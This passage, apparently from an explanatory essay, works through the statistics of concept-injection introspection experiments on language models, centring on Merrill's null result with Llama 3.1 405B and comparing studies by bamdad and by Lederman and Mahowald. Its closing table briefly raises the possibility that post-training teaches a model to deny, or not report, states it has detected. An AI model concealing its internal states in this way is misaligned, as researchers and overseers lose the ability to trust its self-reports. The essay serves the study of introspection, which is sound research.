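In a made-up example, an injection shifts the answer to the detection question toward "yes" by 0.4 logits under the old prompt, and the answers to unrelated questions by 0.3. Under the new prompt, the shifts are 4.4 and 0.9. Subtracting the unrelated shift from the detection shift leaves 0.1 under the old prompt and 3.5 under the new one. The gain is therefore 3.4 logits, so most of the improvement is specific to the detection question. If the unrelated answers had shifted by 4.3 under the new prompt, the gain would be zero, even though the model would say "yes" far more often.

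The unrelated questions need the same background document and injected tokens as the detection question, and similar starting values of *L*. Otherwise, drift towards uncertainty could create or hide a gain. A positive gain still doesn't show that the model can identify the concept or tell an injection from an unusual prompt, so the experimenter also needs the wrong-concept and gaslight trials.

If the new prompt fails these tests, its "yes" answers don't support the "bad prompt" objection. But they don't strengthen the original denials as evidence against introspective access either, because a prompt that manufactures detections doesn't fairly test what the model could have reported.

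## How much a null result proves, worked through on Llama 3.1 405B

An experiment that produces no false detections may also have had little chance of producing true ones. A null result is strong evidence against introspective access only if a model with access would probably have succeeded.

Merrill, an independent researcher, gave Lindsey's test to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, and recorded no successes in 400 injected trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. He reported the result in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. However, Lederman and Mahowald report that the same model detects injections.

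### Merrill's experiment

Merrill wanted to know whether any large post-trained model can introspect. Lindsey's results fit that idea, but they could also mean that the ability comes from Anthropic's training methods, or that only the most capable Claude models have it. Llama 3.1 405B was the closest open model to Claude Opus that Merrill could find, though Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus. He expected weaker results than Lindsey's, but not zero.

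The main experiment had these parts:

- Two concepts, "love" and "all caps".
- Five injection strengths: 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18.
- Two versions of the prompt, one of them Lindsey's script.
- 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt, which makes 400.
- 40 control trials for each prompt, which makes 80.

Merrill injected the vectors at layer 84 of 126, because Lindsey's best results came from about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers using Lindsey's four criteria. Merrill ran Llama in FP8 so that it would fit on hardware he could afford to rent. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, so it rounds more coarsely than the usual 16-bit format.

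No answer met all four criteria. For "all caps", the model wrote coherent answers up to a strength of about 11 but didn't mention the concept. At higher strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. One answer began with a remark about not operating as a human would, then repeated "caps" dozens of times. For "love", this change came at a lower strength. Merrill tried smaller steps in strength around the change, then tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but still found no successes.

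He tentatively concludes that introspective awareness, as Lindsey measures it, probably comes from Anthropic's post-training of its largest models. But he says the null result falsifies the idea that large post-trained models in general can introspect.

Like Lindsey's score, his zero combines detection and identification, so it does not mean that the model gave 400 denials.

### What zero successes can rule out

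Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, *p*. The chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher, the experiment would come out at zero less than 5% of the time. The bound depends on which trials go into it:

| Trials with no "yes" that counts | *n* | Highest plausible rate |
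|---|---|---|
| All injected trials | 400 | 0.75% |
| One concept | 200 | 1.5% |
| One strength | 80 | 3.7% |
| One combination of concept, strength and prompt | 20 | 13.9% |
| All control trials (false positives) | 80 | 3.7% |

The 0.75% bound applies only if the success rate is the same in every combination, which is unlikely. Lindsey's 20% was the rate at the best layer and strength he tried, and most other settings did worse. If Llama had a similar peak, most of its successes would come from one or two combinations, and the other trials would add almost nothing.

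Even so, 20 trials are enough to make a rate like Lindsey's, about 20%, unlikely in any combination that Merrill tested. If the true rate were 20%, all 20 trials would fail only 1.2% of the time. But Lindsey's figure comes from about ten successes in 50 trials, so the true rate for Opus 4.1 could be as low as 11%. All 20 trials would fail about 10% of the time at that rate, and 36% of the time at a rate of 5%.

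Three of the five strengths were also above the point where the text broke down, so 240 of the 400 trials had little chance of passing the coherence criterion. Counting only the other 160 raises the upper bound on a uniform success rate from 0.75% to 1.9%.

### Why more trials can't replace more concepts

Merrill's 200 trials on "love" are good evidence about "love" but not about other concepts. In Gemma3-27B, detection rates for individual concepts ranged from 0% to 100%. If half of all concepts were undetectable in Llama, two concepts chosen at random would both be undetectable a quarter of the time.

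The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the share of concepts the model can't detect. If that share were 22%, two concepts chosen at random would both be undetectable about 5% of the time. Failures on two concepts are therefore compatible with a model that can detect as many as 78% of concepts, however many trials the experimenter runs on each. Failures on five random concepts would be much stronger evidence, because if half of all concepts were undetectable, all five would be undetectable only 3% of the time.

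Merrill probably did not choose his two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at random. He describes them as part of Lindsey's set, says both worked for Lindsey, and says he tested only two because of his budget. However, neither is among the 50 words Lindsey used to measure the 20% success rate. The "all caps" vector comes from a separate demonstration. So Opus has no published success rate on these two concepts to compare with Llama's zero.

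### A null result that passed its controls

All these bounds assume that the injection was strong enough to detect. *Same size, different mind*, a small study on bamdad's personal blog, shows what can happen when it isn't. Bamdad injected six concepts into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with 216 injected trials per model. The first run found no successes in any model, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which other researchers had found signs of detection.

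The experiment looked sound. The model never claimed to detect an injection when there was none or when the injected vector was a random one of the same length, and the grader correctly passed an ideal answer. By the formula above, zero successes in 216 trials rules out success rates over 1.4%.

The blogger then used KL divergence to measure how much the injection changed the model's next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It was 0.012 for the concept vectors and 0.009 for random vectors of the same length, so the concept vectors had barely more effect than random ones. The injection strength came from an earlier project that had tuned it for coherent text, and it was 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's.

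bamdad set a new strength based on Lindsey's before looking at any new detection results. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then succeeded on 5 of 216 trials, or 2.3%, and both kinds of control stayed at zero. This is above the 1.4% that the first run had seemed to rule out. The first bound was correct for the weak injections, but it did not apply to the model's ability to detect stronger ones.

The new result is small. If injections made no difference, five successes across equal numbers of injected and uninjected trials would all occur in the injected trials about 3% of the time. bamdad also replaced the grading system between the runs because an outage had turned some grades into false negatives. This change may explain part of the improvement, although the KL measurement independently shows that the first injections were weak.

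The chat version of the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, shows how a joint score can hide detection. At the new strength, it claimed an injected thought on 47% of injected trials and on none of the controls. But it never named the right concept, so it scored zero by Lindsey's criteria, as Llama did.

### The weight of *n* denials

A null result can be turned into a change in belief by asking how often a model *with* access would produce it. Here "access" means that the model can report an injected state if the injection leaves one and the question is suitable. Such a model could still deny *n* injections in a row for three reasons:

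- The injection left nothing to report. Call the chance of this *s*.
- The injection left a state, but the prompt failed to elicit a report. Call the chance of this *b*, given that there was a state.
- The injection and the prompt both worked, but the model missed every time. If its hit rate in these conditions is *h*, the chance of *n* misses is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives:

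*P*(*n* denials, given access) = *s* + (1 − *s*) · [ *b* + (1 − *b*) · (1 − *h*)ⁿ ]

Running more trials shrinks (1 − *h*)ⁿ towards zero but doesn't change the rest of the formula, so the probability can never fall below *s* + (1 − *s*) · *b*.

A model without access and with no false positives would deny every injection, so for such a model the probability of *n* denials is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the updated belief. If *π* is the probability of access before the experiment and *P* is the result of the formula:

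belief in access after *n* denials = *π* · *P* / ( *π* · *P* + 1 − *π* )

The next table assumes even odds (*π* = 50%) and a hit rate of 20%. The values of *s* and *b* are illustrative, not estimates for any model. The first pair represents an experiment with few checks, the second a well-checked one, and the third an ideal one where neither objection could apply.

| Denials in a row | *s* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.02, *b* = 0.1 | *s* = 0, *b* = 0 |
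|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 45.2% | 44.4% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 28.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| 400 | 37.5% | 10.6% | Almost 0% |

For the experiment with few checks, the chance of 20 misses in 20 trials is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The part in square brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.012 = 0.506, and *P* is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.506 = 0.605. If the odds start even, belief in access falls to 0.605 / 1.605, or about 38%.

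Another 380 denials would lower that figure by only 0.2 percentage points. Checking the injection or the prompt would lower it much more. If the experimenter showed that the injection had almost certainly left a state, reducing *s* from 0.2 to 0.02, the same 20 denials would lower belief to 34%. Reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.1 instead would lower it to 22%. Checking the prompt has the larger effect here only because the example gives the prompt a higher chance of failing.

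A reader who starts with a different belief can multiply their odds of access by *P* to get the odds after the denials. After 20 trials, *P* is 0.60 in the first column, 0.13 in the second and 0.012 in the third. A reader who started at 4 to 1 in favour of access would still favour it in the first column, at 2.4 to 1, but not in the second, at about 1 to 2.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that each obstacle affects either all the trials or none of them. This is reasonable when the experimenter repeats the same vector, layer, strength and prompt, since a prompt that fails on the first trial will probably fail on the twentieth. If the obstacles varied at random between trials, more trials would help.

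Testing more concepts gives the injection several chances to leave a state. If *k* concepts each have an independent chance *s* of leaving nothing, and all of them use the same prompt, then:

*P* = *b* + (1 − *b*) · [ *s* + (1 − *s*) · (1 − *h*)ⁿ ]ᵏ

With *s* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 and 20 trials per concept, belief in access falls from 38% with one concept to 34% with two and 33% with five. After that, only a different prompt can lower it much further. A second prompt helps less if it is very similar to the first, because the same tendency to deny could make both fail.

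False positives weaken the evidence slightly. If the model says "yes" on a share *F* of trials without detecting anything, then even a model without access might not deny every time. The experimenter can allow for this by replacing (1 − *h*)ⁿ with [(1 − *h*) / (1 − *F*)]ⁿ. Merrill's controls leave an *F* of up to 3.7% plausible. For 20 trials at a hit rate of 20%, an *F* of 3.7% would raise the term from 0.012 to 0.025, which hardly matters compared with *s* and *b*.

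The value of *h* matters much more. It has to be the hit rate a model with access would achieve under this experiment's settings and scoring rule. Using 20% for Llama because Opus 4.1 scored 20% assumes that the best layer and strength for Opus also work well for Llama.

### Detection in the same model

Lederman and Mahowald's results make it possible to check that assumption, because they tested Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts.

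| | Lederman and Mahowald | Merrill |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 | 2 |
| Layers | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths | 7 to 10 | 5 to 18, then finer steps |
| Prompt | Lindsey's script | Lindsey's script and another version |
| What counts as a success | Detection and identification, scored separately | All four of Lindsey's criteria together |
| Answers in the denominator | Coherent answers and general denials of mental states | All answers |
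| False positives | 0 of 50 | 0 of 80 |
| Result | Detection 4.3% to 31.7%, identification 0.7% to 12.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 400 |

The prompt does not explain the difference, because half of Merrill's trials used the same script. Lindsey's wording can elicit claims of detection from this model, at least with other injections, which is evidence against a strong version of the "bad prompt" objection. Some of those claims may only show a readiness to agree that someone injected a thought, since the injected models often said the same about another model.

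The choice of layer explains much more. Detection peaked at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model, and was lowest at layer 70. Identification was lowest at layer 80. Merrill tested only layers 70 to 100, where Lederman and Mahowald's rates suggest he should have expected very few successes. He chose layer 84 partly because pilot runs on smaller models gave the clearest results at a similar depth.

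The vector strengths narrow the comparison further. Lederman and Mahowald left strengths 3 to 6 out of their main results because, even at the best layer, fewer than 25% of usable answers claimed a detection. At strength 11, almost none of the answers were coherent. Of Merrill's five original strengths, only strength 10 falls between these limits. The two experiments may scale their vectors differently, but the answers became incoherent at similar strengths in both. If the scales match, only 80 of Merrill's original 400 trials used a suitable strength.

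In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the model named the right concept in 0.7% of usable answers at layer 80. At that rate, 80 trials would produce no successes 57% of the time. Even if all 400 trials had been usable, the chance of no successes would have been 6%. Merrill's scoring was also stricter, since Lederman and Mahowald accepted loosely related concepts and excluded garbled answers from the total. His null result is therefore close to what we would expect from their experiment for a late layer.

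The formula shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose *s* and *b* are both zero, so neither objection applies, but a model with access would succeed on only 0.7% of trials under these conditions. After 80 failures, belief in access falls from 50% to 36%. That is about the same as in the example with few checks, although here the only problem is a low hit rate. These inputs are also illustrative, particularly because they use Lederman and Mahowald's identification rate as Merrill's chance of success.

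Injecting at layer 30 would have been a much better test. At that layer the model named the right concept in 12.9% of usable answers. If Merrill's two concepts were typical, the chance of getting no successes in 80 trials there would be less than 1%, even if only half of the answers were coherent.

Lederman and Mahowald's figures are also skewed, in their case towards favourable settings, because they kept only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. They found no false positives in 50 controls, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Their 4.3% at layer 70 is therefore not good evidence of detection, but the 31.7% at layer 30 is far too high for false positives at that rate to explain.

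### What Merrill's result says about post-training

Merrill suggests that positive results in open models don't contradict his null result, because they may reflect an internal signal that never reaches the model's answer. This could be true of the signals researchers have found in intermediate layers, including the gate circuit in Gemma3-27B. But it doesn't explain Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates, which come from written answers by the same model Merrill tested.

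Results from a smaller Meta model also count against the explanation that only Anthropic's post-training enables a model to pass the strict test. Hahami and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B both detected and named the concept on 20% of trials in their best setting. Choosing the best setting inflates that figure, but a real success rate of even a few percent would show that Anthropic's post-training isn't required.

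Merrill's experiment rules out the strong claim that any large post-trained model will do about as well as Opus 4.1 when an experimenter reuses Lindsey's settings. It leaves open whether Llama would pass the strict test at its own best layer. It also can't show that Anthropic's post-training caused Opus's success, because the two models differ in many other ways, including architecture and pretraining data.

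A reader asked in the comments on the post whether drift towards uncertainty and concept leakage, the explanations in *Introspection or entropy?*, could account for such results without post-training. Merrill liked the idea but replied that a study with no Anthropic models couldn't settle a claim about Anthropic's training. He thought the decisive test would be to ask Claude about the wrong concept after an injection, which only someone at Anthropic could do. The reader agreed.

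### Which checks the experiment passed

Merrill lists several reasons his result might be wrong. The 8-bit format could have disturbed the model's activations, his injection code might differ from Anthropic's, and the two concepts might be hard for Llama. He also didn't look for gates that could be hiding a detection.

Merrill could address the first two concerns with one more run, using his code and 8-bit model to try to reproduce Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate at layer 30. If he reproduced it, neither the format nor the code would be a likely cause of the null result at layer 84. If the rate was zero at layer 30 too, he would have reason to suspect his set-up before drawing any conclusion about Llama.

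The most serious failure is that Merrill found no strength at which the injection visibly affected the answer and the model could still report on it. At low strengths the answers were coherent but showed no sign of the concept, and at strengths high enough for the concept to appear, the answers were incoherent. The coherent answers may therefore be correct denials, and the incoherent ones are not denials.

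| Check | Outcome in Merrill's experiment | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Control trials with the same prompts | Passed, with 0 false positives in 80 | These prompts rarely produce false detections without an injection |
| The vector represents the concept | Passed, since strong injections made the model write about it | The vectors were not meaningless |
| A visible effect in coherent text | Failed at every strength | The "nothing to report" objection remains open at low strengths, and the garbled answers are not evidence about access |
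| A trace at the last token before the answer | Not run | The injection may or may not have left a state when the answer began |
| A wide range of layers | Partly passed, with four layers from 70 to 100 | The null result applies only to late layers |
| Enough concepts | Failed, with two | The result doesn't show what share of concepts the model can detect |
| Different wordings | Partly passed, with two prompts, one of which elicits detections in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment | The prompt is probably not the only obstacle, but a better one might still help |
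| Detection scored apart from identification | Graded separately, but the main result is the joint score | The zero is evidence about strict success, not about detection alone |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | Not run | The model may have detected injections without reporting them |
| Learned denial | Not run | Post-training may or may not be hiding reports |
| Enough trials | Passed for a 20% success rate in a single combination, failed for 5% | A rate like Lindsey's is unlikely in the combinations tested, but a low rate is not |
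| A known positive result with the same code and number format | Not run | A fault in the set-up could have caused the null result |
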